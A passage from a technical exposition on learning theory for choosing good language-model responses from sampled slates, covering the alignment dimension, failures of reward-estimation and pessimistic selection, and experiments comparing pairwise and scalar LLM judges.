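The definition requires a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. Other theories use regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the learned policy's average reward. Joshi and colleagues use it for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. With binary rewards and γ-coverage, the best achievable average is 1, so regret equals the probability of a bad response. If some questions have no good response, regret is lower than that probability because it doesn't count unavoidable failures. With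 graded rewards, a regret of 0.1 could mean that every response is slightly worse than the best one or that a tenth of responses are worthless.

A third measure is the win rate, the probability that the policy's response is preferred to an opponent's. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses the win rate of a Best-of-N response against an ordinary response from the same model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that no other measure makes sense when the data are only pairwise comparisons. They require that a measure rise with the probability of being preferred, and that it weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. Only win rates satisfy both requirements, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Hanneke and colleagues can ask for good responses instead of winning ones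 because an acceptance set contains information that comparisons don't.

The win rate has a drawback as a target. If the policy is good with probability p, the reference policy with probability q, and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is

½ + (p − q)/2.

For the firm, a policy that gives good responses 90% of the time wins 85% of the time, and a perfect policy wins only 90% of the time. If the reference policy is already good 80% of the time, a perfect policy wins only 60% of the time. In their open problem on forced preferences, Hanneke and colleagues ask for a response that beats a fresh one from π_ref with probability 1 − ε. If rewards are binary and ties are broken by coin toss, the firm could not reach that target for any ε below 0.1.

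Graded rewards without ties remove this ceiling, but a high win rate is then weak evidence of quality. The best of 15 responses beats a sixteenth response with probability 15/16, even if all 16 are useless.

The most demanding of the four measures is closeness to an ideal distribution of responses. In *Beyond RLHF*, the target is an ideal language model whose more probable responses annotators tend to prefer, and the error is the KL divergence between the ideal model and the learned one. The paper argues against reward maximisation because the penalty weight β ought to shrink to zero as data accumulate, which leaves a policy that gives a single response to each prompt. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also proves convergence to a target policy, but its target is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

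If the ideal model gives only good responses, a KL divergence of 0.105 or less from it to the learned model implies that at least 90% of the learned model's responses are good. But good responses don't imply a small divergence. A selector that returns the same stock answer whenever it can may be right every time, yet the KL divergence to it from an ideal model that varies its answers may be infinite. The published tournament's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit how the comparator ranks one good response against another.

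### When an automatic verifier supplies the labels

Hanneke and colleagues say that their formulation "captures exactly inference-time alignment with verifiable rewards". The automatic checks in RLVR also give rewards of 0 or 1. But RLVR updates the model and checks responses from the updated versions, whereas Hanneke and colleagues' learner receives responses only from a fixed π_ref.

A more serious difficulty is that a program that can check training responses can often check new ones too. A proof checker, for example, works just as well on new theorems. If the firm had such a checker for its customers' questions, it would need no training data. It would run the checker on all 15 responses and return one that passed, failing only on the 3.5% of slates with no good response.

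The learning problem arises when reliable labels exist only in training. A textbook mathematics problem comes with an answer key and a programming exercise may have unit tests, but a new problem or a customer's request comes with neither. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides whether a response meets each one. A new prompt has no such list until somebody writes it. Because the criteria are weighted, the total score need not be 0 or 1.

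Learning can also help when the checker available at test time is poor. Suppose the firm's checker passes 5% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. Returning a random response from those that pass would then fail on about 20% of questions, compared with 3.5% with a perfect checker. A learned selector might beat the firm's checker if the firm could afford better labels for training.

Checkers also make mistakes in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these as random errors, with one rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting correct ones, and derives corrections to the training signal. Such random errors break realizability. If a checker instead makes the same mistake on the same response every time, the theorem can still apply, provided R contains the checker's rule. Its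 guarantee then covers passing the check, not correctness.

### One labelled response per prompt

Hanneke and colleagues regard the need for several responses per training prompt as one of the main constraints of their theory. They attribute it to a technical requirement that training and test examples be interchangeable. They therefore ask which reward classes are learnable when each training prompt comes with one response and a good-or-bad label, but the learner still receives a full slate at test time. They conjecture that the alignment dimension might also determine which classes are learnable in this setting.

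They add that for binary rewards one response or two makes almost no difference, since in either case all the sampled responses may well be good or all bad. For their own proof, however, it makes a large difference. A training pair only has to resemble a pair from the test slate, so two responses and a tie option are already enough. A single response never forms a mixed pair, and the comparator has nothing to train on. (A single response from π_ref also differs from a demonstration, because it may be bad.)

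The conjecture matters only for reward classes with finite alignment dimension and infinite VC dimension. If R has finite VC dimension, the classification approach of learning r* first also works with single labelled responses. The learner needs enough labels to get the rule's error rate down to ε/(2k) per response, which keeps the chance of any mistake in a slate of k to at most ε/2. When the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of labels guarantees learning r*, but the learner may still be able to pick a good response.

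## The alignment dimension: counting independent preferences

Suppose the firm's staff have judged pairs of responses to several thousand old questions, and a new question arrives with an unjudged pair. The old judgements help only if the reward class R links them to the new pair. If some reward functions in R fit every old judgement but differ on which new response is good, the program can only guess. The alignment dimension measures how many pairs can have winners that are independent of one another under R.

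### Shattering pairs of responses

The definition that Hanneke and colleagues give concerns triples (x, y, y′), each made up of a prompt and two responses to it. R alignment-shatters a set of triples if it can produce every pattern of strict winners on them. In other words, for every way of naming one winner in each pair, R contains a reward function r with

r(x, winner) = 1 and r(x, loser) = 0 in all the pairs at once.

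The alignment dimension d is the size of the largest set of triples that R shatters. If R shatters sets of every finite size, d is infinite, and if it can't shatter any triple, d is 0. Triples in the set may share a prompt.

For example, take one question about a router and one about an invoice, with two responses to each. R shatters the two pairs if it contains these four reward functions:

| | Router, response 1 | Router, response 2 | Invoice, response 1 | Invoice, response 2 |
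|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the staff report that response 1 wins on the router, r₁ and r₂ remain, and they rank the invoice responses differently. If R contained only r₁, r₂ and r₃, a win for response 2 on the router would leave only r₃, which also determines the winner on the invoice. A function that accepted all four responses couldn't replace r₄, because it would produce two ties.

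Hanneke and colleagues prove that a binary reward class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. If this dimension is infinite, any finite training set can leave most of the winners undetermined.

The dimension is easy to work out when quality depends on a single measurement. In the cut-off example, the response that covers fewer repair steps can never be the strict winner, so d is 0. If a response is instead good when its length lies between two unknown limits, the class has VC dimension 2 but alignment dimension 1. Either of two lengths can win, so d is at least 1, but it cannot be 2. Two pairs would need four different lengths, because a length in both pairs would have to win one and lose the other. If the shortest and longest belong to different pairs, a rule that accepts both accepts all four, leaving no losers. If they belong to the same pair, the middle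 two form the other pair, and a rule that accepts the shortest and third-shortest also accepts the second-shortest, so the middle pair has no loser.

### Limits on the dimension

Two pairs in a shattered set can't share a response if they have the same prompt. One of the patterns would require the shared response to win the first pair and lose the second, so one reward function would have to give it both 1 and 0. The 15 responses in one of the firm's slates form 105 pairs, but a shattered set can include at most seven of them.

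The alignment dimension is never larger than the VC dimension of R. By the previous argument, the first responses in d shattered pairs are d different points. Any pattern of good and bad labels on these points corresponds to a pattern of winners, where the first response wins if its label is good and loses if its label is bad. R produces every pattern of winners, so it also produces every pattern of labels. The two dimensions are equal if every prompt has just two possible responses and exactly one of them is good, because comparing the responses is then equivalent to labeling one of them.

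A finite class also satisfies

d ≤ log₂|R|,

because shattering d pairs takes 2^d patterns of winners and each reward function produces at most one. A firm that writes down 1,000 candidate standards has an alignment dimension of at most 9, and one that writes down a million has at most 19. Every finite class is therefore learnable.

Adding reward functions to R can raise d but never lower it. The theory requires R to contain the customers' true standard, and a broader R is more likely to do so. But if R contains every possible reward function, and infinitely many prompts have at least two responses each, then d is infinite and no number of judgements is enough for the firm to learn.

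### A threshold that changes with the prompt

Customers may accept a rough answer to a hard question and expect a polished answer to an easy one. To model this, describe each response by n features, which are numbers collected in a vector φ(x, y). A vector w gives each feature a weight, and the score w·φ(x, y) is the weighted sum. A response is good when

w·φ(x, y) > b(x),

where the threshold b(x) can be any number and can change arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. R contains every combination of weights and thresholds, but each reward function uses the same weights for all prompts. This isn't one of the three examples in the paper by Hanneke and colleagues, but its dimension follows from their definition by a short derivation.

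The VC dimension of this class is infinite. For any number of prompts with one response each, we can produce any pattern of labels by setting each prompt's threshold just below its response's score if the response should be good, and just above it otherwise. Even if the firm knew the weights exactly, it would learn nothing about the threshold for a new question from thousands of judgements on old ones.

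Now suppose that y is good and y′ is bad for the same prompt. Then

w·φ(x, y) > b(x) ≥ w·φ(x, y′), and therefore w·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) > 0.

On every mixed pair, the sign of a weighted sum of feature differences identifies the winner, so the threshold is no longer needed. Similarly, in the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

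To see that d is at most n, suppose R shattered n + 1 pairs, and let v_i be the feature difference in pair i, first response minus second. Any n + 1 vectors with n components are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_i, not all zero, for which the sum of c_i v_i is zero. Because R shatters the pairs, some weight vector w makes the first response win wherever c_i is positive and the second win wherever c_i is negative. Then c_i (w·v_i) is positive wherever c_i isn't zero, so these terms have a positive sum. But their sum is w·0, which is zero, so R can't shatter n + 1 pairs.

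The bound is exact if there are n different prompts whose pairs have linearly independent feature differences. For any choice of winners, some w then scores every winner above its loser, and a threshold between each pair's two scores makes the winner good and the loser bad.

Suppose the firm uses two features, the share of repair steps covered and politeness on a scale from 0 to 1. One response has values (0.8, 0.3) and another has (0.5, 0.9). With weights (3, 1) they score 2.7 and 2.4, so the first is better. With weights (1, 1) they score 1.1 and 1.4, so the second is better. The program has to learn how much customers value repair steps relative to politeness, but not whether a score of 2.4 is good enough for this question. Because there are only two features, d is at most 2.

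Comparing responses can thus be far easier than judging them in isolation. The program doesn't need the thresholds because γ-coverage makes it very likely that the slate contains a good response, and if any response in the slate is good, the one with the highest true score is too. But the program can't detect when no response is good, because that depends on the threshold, so the firm couldn't use it to decide which questions to pass to a human.

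The weights, in contrast, can't vary freely with the prompt. Suppose the firm uses one feature, the level of technical detail, and some customers want more of it and others less. If nothing in the prompt shows which kind of customer is asking, the weight can be +1 or −1 independently for each prompt. Knowing the winner for one prompt then doesn't help predict the winner for any other, so with infinitely many prompts d is infinite.

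### Comparisons as partially defined functions

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, developed the theory of partial rules that the proof for finite d relies on. Their rules label each point 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means undefined. Shattering still requires every pattern of 0s and 1s, and a ⋆ never counts towards a pattern. With this definition of VC dimension, they prove that a partial class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (*Comparative Learning* traces the definition to them and to a 1995 paper by Bartlett and Long.)

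Each reward function in R defines a partial rule that labels a pair of responses 0 if the first has the higher reward, 1 if the second does, and ⋆ if they tie. These rules form the partial comparison class. This class shatters a set of triples exactly when R alignment-shatters the set, because a pattern of 0s and 1s specifies a strict winner for each triple. The alignment dimension of R is therefore the VC dimension of this class, so results about partial classes apply directly to alignment.

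Alon and colleagues were mainly motivated by data with a margin, where no point lies close to the boundary between the two labels. Margins matter for the threshold example because a reward model's final layer computes a score w·φ(x, y), where φ may contain thousands of numbers, and the bound d ≤ n is weak when n is large, even if φ stays fixed. If w has length 1, feature differences have length at most D, and good and bad responses to the same prompt always differ in score by at least g, then d is at most (D/g)², however many features there are. To see why, suppose R shatters d pairs with feature differences v₁, …, v_d. Some choice of signs makes ±v₁ ± … ± v_d no longer than D√d, because the squared length averages at most dD² over all choices. The weight vector for the matching pattern of winners gives this sum a score of at least dg. A vector of length 1 can't give it a score above D√d,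 so dg ≤ D√d. With D = 2 and g = 0.1, d is at most 400.

Choosing a winner for every tie removes the gaps. In the threshold example, the sign of w·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) can also decide ties, and the completed class still has VC dimension at most n. This doesn't work for every partial class, since Alon and colleagues construct one of VC dimension 1 for which every completion has infinite VC dimension.

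The same can happen with comparisons. Each point of their class becomes a prompt with two possible responses, and each partial rule becomes a reward function. Only the first response is good where the rule is 0, only the second where it is 1, and both where it is undefined. This reward class has alignment dimension 1, so it is learnable. But its comparison class becomes unlearnable by the usual VC standard if every reward function must have a complete rule.

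ERM fails on partial classes too. One example from Alon and colleagues is the class of all rules on n points that are 0 on half of the points and undefined on the other half. Always answering 0 makes no mistakes, because realizable data never fall where the true rule is undefined. But a learner that has to return a rule from the class must identify which half the true rule covers, and this takes a number of examples proportional to n. Their general learner doesn't produce an explicit rule. It keeps the training data and uses them to predict each new point, much like a nearest-neighbour method.

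### Comparison with the multiclass dimensions

In multiclass learning, the learner must name the one correct answer to each prompt. The Natarajan dimension, from the late 1980s, closely resembles the alignment dimension. It is the largest number of prompts for which we can pick two answers per prompt so that, whichever one we then choose for each prompt, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. A finite Natarajan dimension guarantees learnability if the number of possible answers is finite. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, proved that this guarantee fails with infinitely many possible answers, by constructing a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn.

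They also proved that a multiclass problem is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced this dimension in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014). It requires a finite set of answer patterns in which each pattern has, for every prompt, a neighbour that differs on that prompt alone. For two prompts with possible answers A, B and C, the patterns AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA form such a set. A learner who knows the answer to one prompt still has two candidates for the other. But no choice of two answers for each prompt gives four combinations that are all among the six patterns, so the set has DS dimension 2 and Natarajan dimension 1.

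If every prompt has exactly one good response, the alignment dimension equals the Natarajan dimension. Two shattered pairs can't share a prompt, because both winners would have to be good, so shattering means realising every combination of two answers per prompt over distinct prompts. The unlearnable class from Brukhim and colleagues has Natarajan dimension 1, so its alignment dimension is also 1 and it is alignment learnable. An algorithm can learn to pick the correct answers out of slates if a reference policy produces each with probability at least γ, even though no algorithm can learn to name them.

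The slate helps because it reduces an unlimited set of answers to a short list. In *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025), the learner has to build such a list itself. The number of examples needed to build the list depends roughly on the DS dimension, while the number needed to choose from it depends on the Natarajan dimension. The firm gets its list from π_ref. Its comparator also needs only two labels, "first" and "second", however many responses are possible.

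Selecting an answer is sometimes harder than writing one. Hanneke and colleagues, in the paper on multiple correct answers, describe a class with infinitely many prompts and three possible answers, where the correct answers to each prompt are either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. A program that writes its own answers can always give 1 and needs no data. But suppose answer 1 is "I'll pass you to a colleague" and the firm's model never writes it, instead giving 2 and 3 half the time each. The model has γ-coverage with γ = ½, since one of the two is always correct. But whether 2 or 3 is correct on one prompt is independent of which is correct on the others, so the alignment dimension is infinite and the selector can only guess on new prompts. The firm could add answer 1 to every slate, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that the slate consists of independent draws from π_ref.

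## Why estimating the reward first can fail

The obvious way to use judged slates is to fit a reward function to them, then return the response in a new slate that it rates highest. Hanneke and colleagues call this the "learn-and-optimize" principle. A learner that follows it chooses a reward function from the training data alone, before it sees the new slate. Best-of-N with a trained reward model works this way, and so does the classification approach, which learns r* by ERM.

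Three reward classes serve as tests for methods that estimate the reward first. All three have infinite VC dimension, so no finite number of labels guarantees learning the reward r*. But the alignment dimension d is 0 for the first two and 1 for the third, so a finite number of labels is enough to learn to improve the reference policy in all three.

### One response that is always good

Suppose the firm's model writes only two responses to each question, a full answer and a one-line answer, each half the time. The full answer is always good. The one-line answer is good for some questions and bad for others, without any pattern, and R contains a reward function for every way of dividing the questions into these two groups. The VC dimension is infinite because the one-line answer can be good or bad independently on infinitely many questions. But d is 0 because the one-line answer is never strictly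 better than the full answer.

Suppose the one-line answer is in fact always bad. ERM may return a function that copies the staff's judgements on the questions they have seen and accepts the one-line answer everywhere else. On a new question, this function rates both responses good, so the program must break a tie. Picking at random from the slate returns the one-line answer half the time, which is no better than the reference policy. If every tie goes to the one-line answer, as in the preprint, the program is wrong on every new question. More judgements don't help if there are enough different questions. If the staff judge m slates and customers are equally likely to ask any of 100m questions, at least 99% of new prompts are ones the staff have never judged.

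A fixed rule that returns a full answer if the slate contains one, and a one-line answer otherwise, solves the problem without any data. No selector could do better when the slate contains only one-line answers, which happens on one question in 32,768 with slates of 15.

ERM can still succeed in this example. The function that rejects the one-line answer on every unjudged question also fits the training data, and it leads the program to pick the full answer. That choice is right even if the function is wrong about every one-line answer it labels. The example shows that fitting the data does not guarantee the right choice when the VC dimension is infinite.

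Predicting exactly which of a slate's k answers are acceptable, as one label out of 2^k, has the same difficulty. The learner would have to know whether each one-line answer is good, which it doesn't need to know to choose one. Hanneke and colleagues show that the DS dimension of this problem is infinite even for slates of two answers.

### A threshold that no binary function can anticipate

In the second example, the failure does not come from a badly chosen function. Each prompt has 2p + 1 possible responses, numbered from 1, and response j is good exactly when j ≤ s(x). The threshold s(x) can be any number from 1 to 2p + 1, and R contains every way of assigning thresholds to prompts. A higher-numbered response is never good when a lower-numbered one is bad, so d is 0 again.

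The learner fails when each prompt's threshold s(x) is drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 2p, and the reference policy writes response s(x), the last good one, half the time and response s(x) + 1, the first bad one, the other half. Judged slates give the learner the thresholds of the prompts they contain but no information about any other prompt.

For an unseen prompt, a binary reward function fixed in advance is just a list of labels a₁, …, a_{2p+1}, each 0 or 1, chosen without knowledge of the threshold. It mislabels response s(x) if that label is 0, and response s(x) + 1 if that label is 1. Averaged over the thresholds, the share of the reference policy's responses that it mislabels is

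(1/4p) · [number of 0s among a₁, …, a_{2p} + number of 1s among a₂, …, a_{2p+1}].

Every response from 2 to 2p adds exactly one to this count, whichever label it has. Only the two ends matter. Labelling response 1 good and response 2p + 1 bad adds nothing, so the smallest possible error is

(2p − 1)/(4p) = ½ − 1/(4p).

The preprint states that the error is at least ½, but the minimum is slightly lower. It is 46.4% with 15 responses (p = 7) and 49.5% with 101, so for large p the best binary function is barely better than a coin toss, as the preprint's argument requires. With only three responses, the minimum is 25%.

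Success in this framework depends on the chosen response, not on the labels, but the number comes out the same. Take a slate that contains both responses. The function picks correctly if it labels them 1 and 0, picks wrongly if it labels them 0 and 1, and leaves a tie otherwise. If the program breaks ties at random, its chance of error is ½ + (a_{s+1} − a_s)/2. When we average over all 2p thresholds, the intermediate labels cancel and leave

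½ + (a_{2p+1} − a₁)/(4p),

which again is at least ½ − 1/(4p).

Returning the lowest-numbered response in the slate does work, and it needs no training data. Hanneke and colleagues derive this choice from a form of pessimism that uses the new slate. The learner discards every reward function that contradicts a training label. It then discards every function that rejects the whole slate, because coverage makes it very likely that the slate contains a good response. It returns only a response that all the remaining functions accept. If the slate contains responses 4 and 5, the remaining thresholds for that prompt are 4 and above. All of them accept response 4, but a threshold of 4 rejects response 5, so the learner returns response 4.

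The second round of discarding is essential. Without it, a threshold of 1 would still be possible, and a pessimist would reject both responses.

### A graded score solves the same example

The main objection to this example is that almost nobody restricts a reward model to two values. With more values, the model could give response j the score −j for every prompt. Best-of-N with this score always returns the lowest-numbered response and so never makes an avoidable mistake. The learner can fix the score before it sees any slate, as the "learn-and-optimize" principle requires. Even a binary function works if it accepts every response and the program breaks ties in favor of the lowest number.

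This remedy works beyond the example, for any reward class with d = 0, as long as there are only countably many responses, which is true of text. For a given prompt, y outranks y′ if some function in R accepts y and rejects y′. Because d = 0, two responses never outrank each other. If y outranks y′, then for any third response z, either z outranks y′ or y outranks z, depending on whether the function that accepts y and rejects y′ accepts or rejects z. These two properties are enough to rank all the responses, possibly with ties, and to represent the ranking by numerical scores.

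If any response in the slate is good, the highest-scoring response is good. If the highest-scoring response were bad and another were good, r* itself would be a function that accepts the good one and rejects the bad one, so the good one would have a higher score.

A suitable real-valued score therefore suffices for every reward class with d = 0. When d is 1 or more, the learner needs data to find the order, and it is less clear that a score learned in advance always suffices. Hanneke and colleagues say that Example 2 does not rule out success with a real-valued reward function, which could carry information about rank, and they leave the question to future work.

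The second example is an argument against learning a good-or-bad classifier and then choosing among the responses it labels good. It doesn't refute reward modelling as practised in RLHF, where the reward models are real-valued too.

A score can also order responses correctly without being close to the true reward. The score −j ranges far outside the interval from 0 to 1, so its squared error is large. Sriraman and Block propose measuring a reward model's error on pairs, regardless of the scale of its scores, and point out that this pairwise error can be zero while the squared error takes any value. They consider the pairwise error closer to how developers train reward models. When rewards are graded, however, a small pairwise error doesn't by itself guarantee a small regret.

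### When pessimism accepts nothing

Pessimism that uses the slate solves the first two examples, but it does not always work. The third example adds a single exception to the first. On all questions but one, the full answer is always good and the one-line answer may be good or bad. On the exceptional question, the roles are swapped. R contains every combination of an exceptional question and a pattern of good and bad for the responses that can vary.

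The dimension d is now 1. Either response can be the strict winner on any one question, since that question may or may not be the exception, but the one-line answer can't win on two questions because there is only one exception.

Suppose the reference policy writes each response half the time, and the training data have not revealed the exception, perhaps because customers never ask that question. The slate for a new question contains both responses. Some of the remaining reward functions class the question as ordinary and assign 0 to the one-line answer, while others class it as the exception and assign 0 to the full answer. The pessimistic reward is therefore 0 for both responses and gives no reason to choose either.

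Pessimism fails here because it gives full weight to every possibility the data don't rule out. Any new question might be the exception, but at most one is, so a learner that ignores this possibility loses very little. The rule that works is to return the full answer whenever the slate contains one, unless the staff have already judged the full answer to that question to be bad.

The rule makes an avoidable mistake only when a slate for the exceptional question contains a full answer. Half the error allowance covers slates with no good response, which leaves ε/2 for avoidable mistakes. The training data therefore need to reveal the exception only if slates with the exceptional question and a full answer make up more than ε/2 of the total. By the same calculation as in the cut-off example, (2/ε) · ln(1/δ) judged slates are enough, which is 93 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

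Pessimism is still useful in other settings, such as offline reinforcement learning and selection with a supplied reward estimate. The example shows only that a learner that requires consistency with the data in its most cautious form can end up with no answer even when a good one is easy to find.

### Which methods the examples rule out

The table shows how four methods perform on the three examples when the program breaks ties at random. A method "succeeds" if it can reach any target error with finitely many judgements and long enough slates.

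| | Any binary function in R that fits the data | Best binary function fixed before the slate | Pessimism that uses the slate | Best real-valued score fixed before the slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | can fail | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Example 2 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Example 3 | can fail | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

For Example 3, a suitable score is ½ for the one-line answer and 1 for the full answer, except where the staff have judged the full answer bad, where it is 0.

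The examples show that neither ERM nor pessimism is a general method, and that a learner can lose all the information that matters for selection by reducing its estimate to "good" or "bad" too early. They don't show that learning a score and then maximising it must fail, since the last column contains no failures.

Hanneke and colleagues conclude that how ties on the new slate are treated matters a great deal. Their procedure uses a comparator instead of a reward estimate. A comparator is more flexible than a score because it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of scores can do. This flexibility isn't obviously an advantage, because the true reward never produces such cycles.

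### Pairwise judges against scalar scores in experiments

Researchers have compared the two approaches directly, mostly using language models as judges. A scalar (or pointwise) judge scores each response on its own, while a pairwise judge reads two responses together and picks the better one. These experiments test whether absolute scores lose information that matters for choosing between responses. They don't test the theorem, because the judges have knowledge from pretraining that the learner in the theory lacks.

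In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Only the second correlation is relevant to selection, which compares responses to the same prompt, and 81% of the variation in the reference labels was between prompts. Choosing the response with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, a measure Landesberg calls recovery.

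Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and two responses to the same prompt received the same score about two-thirds of the time. Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of the pairs, the scores had tied although the reference labels differed. The pairwise judgements on those pairs were 78.5% accurate, so the judge could often tell the responses apart even though its scores hid the difference. (Five hundred of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the recovery figures.)

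Making the scores finer recovered much less. In a pilot on 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie helps only if the added precision reflects quality, and here it seems to have been mostly noise.

The advantage on pairs did not carry over to larger slates. When GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four responses on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons, at 68.6% against 79.8%, though on only 40 prompts. In both cases, the comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they suggest that judging pairs better does not guarantee choosing better from a larger slate.

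Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, chose among eight candidate responses with a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances to the next round. Five language-model judges voted on each comparison, each considering a different aspect of the solution, such as its logic. To isolate the effect of comparing responses, a second method had the same judges approve or reject each response separately and returned the one with the most approvals. The experiment also included a scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

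The table shows results for candidates written by GPT-5.2. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The first four columns show the percentage correct. The last shows the average value of the chosen move, in pawns, according to a chess engine.

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess move | Best chess move |
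|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| Approval by five aspect judges | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Pairwise, one general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| Pairwise, five aspect judges | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

In every column, the same judges did better by comparing solutions than by approving them separately. Guan and Du tested this difference statistically for two of their three generators, and the 95% interval excluded zero in seven of the ten cases. But how the judge was instructed mattered at least as much as whether it compared solutions. A pairwise judge asked only which solution was better did worse than separate approvals by the aspect judges. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator, it did not beat the scalar reward model on any of the five tasks. On AIME, dividing the judgment into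 aspects added 13 points to pairwise judging with GPT-5.2, while switching from approval to comparison added fewer than five.

Guan and Du found no cycles in individual judges' preferences in 89–98% of the triples of candidates they examined, so a numerical score could have represented most of these preferences, at least within a triple. The gain from comparing probably came from easier or more precise judgements rather than from the comparator's freedom to form cycles.

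Judges trained specifically for comparison show larger gains. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests judges that reason in writing before they choose between two responses. Choosing among 32 candidates in a knockout tournament, the 32-billion-parameter judge picked a correct response on 77.4% of questions across three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and science, against 55.8% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model. The gap can't be attributed to comparison alone, because the two models also have different base models and training data, and only the judge reasons in writing.

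Another result from the same work suggests that the written reasoning matters. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test made up of pairs of responses, the pairwise judge that writes out its reasoning scored 98.3%, while one with the same base model and training data but no written reasoning scored 90.9%. The scalar model scored 98.1%. How the program combined the verdicts made little difference. With eight solutions to choose from for each mathematics problem, the knockout reached 90.0% and Elo ratings, which turn comparison results into one score per response, reached 90.3%.

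*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on 432,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions and also selected solutions by knockout. It reports a relative improvement of 40–60% over baseline reward models on the harder half of the problems. This judge also reasons in writing, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), so the result has the same confound.

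*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. It compares scalar reward models with generative ones, which write out their judgements, and with policies trained by DPO. The scalar models were the best at telling preferred responses from others. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, chose correctly in 70% of pairs and had the best Best-of-N results among models of similar size. Generative models don't necessarily compare responses in pairs, so this is only indirect evidence about pairwise judging.

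Scalar scores also take less computation to use. The survey describes them as the usual choice when many candidates or training updates need the same kind of reward, because a program can compute a response's score once and reuse it. For 15 responses, a scalar model needs 15 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 105 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only 14, but judges often favour whichever response comes first, so Guan and Du ran every comparison in both orders. They estimate that their method uses up to about four times as many input tokens as approving each response separately.

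## How many examples suffice, and how many are necessary

Hanneke and colleagues prove that their tournament procedure works for every reward class with a finite alignment dimension d. They do this by showing that an accurate comparator leads to a good choice and counting the judgements needed to make the comparator accurate.

### Why the response with the most wins is good

The program compares every pair of responses in the slate, gives each winner one point and returns the response with the most points, breaking ties at random. Suppose the slate contains B bad responses and at least one good one, and the comparator picks the good response in every pair of one good and one bad response.

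Every good response then beats all B bad ones, so it scores at least B. Every bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it scores at most B − 1. The leaders are therefore all good. If 3 of the firm's 15 responses are good, each of the three scores at least 12, and no bad response scores more than 11.

How the comparator breaks ties between good responses does not matter, because it only affects which good response wins. The comparator might prefer the longer of two good responses, for example, or have cyclic preferences among three.

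A knockout tournament would give the same guarantee with 14 comparisons instead of 105, because a good response could lose only to another good one. But a single mistake can let a bad response win a knockout, and comparing every pair tolerates more mistakes. Suppose there are G good responses and B bad ones, and the comparator gets e of the good-bad pairs wrong. The good responses win GB − e comparisons against bad ones and G(G − 1)/2 among themselves, so the best of them scores at least their average, B − e/G + (G − 1)/2. A bad response scores at most B − 1 + e, so it can catch up only if e is at least G/2. With three good responses in the slate, it would need at least two mistakes.

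### Predicting winners with the one-inclusion graph

The comparator learns from one random pair per judged slate, and tied pairs are discarded. In the firm's data, 32% of pairs are mixed, meaning not tied, so 1,000 judged questions leave about 320 comparisons. The winner of each comparison is the response that r* ranks higher, so the problem is realizable for the partial comparison class, which has VC dimension d.

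Since ERM can fail on partial classes, Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph method, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in the late 1980s. To predict the winner of a new pair, the learner adds it to the n training pairs and lists every pattern of strict winners that R can produce on all n + 1 pairs. Each pattern is a point in a graph, and a line joins two patterns if they differ on exactly one pair.

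The training data fix the winners of n pairs. If only one pattern agrees with them, that pattern also gives the winner of the new pair. Otherwise two patterns agree, and a line in the graph joins them. The learner gives every line in the graph a direction, without regard to which pair is new, and predicts the winner given by whichever pattern the line between the two points to.

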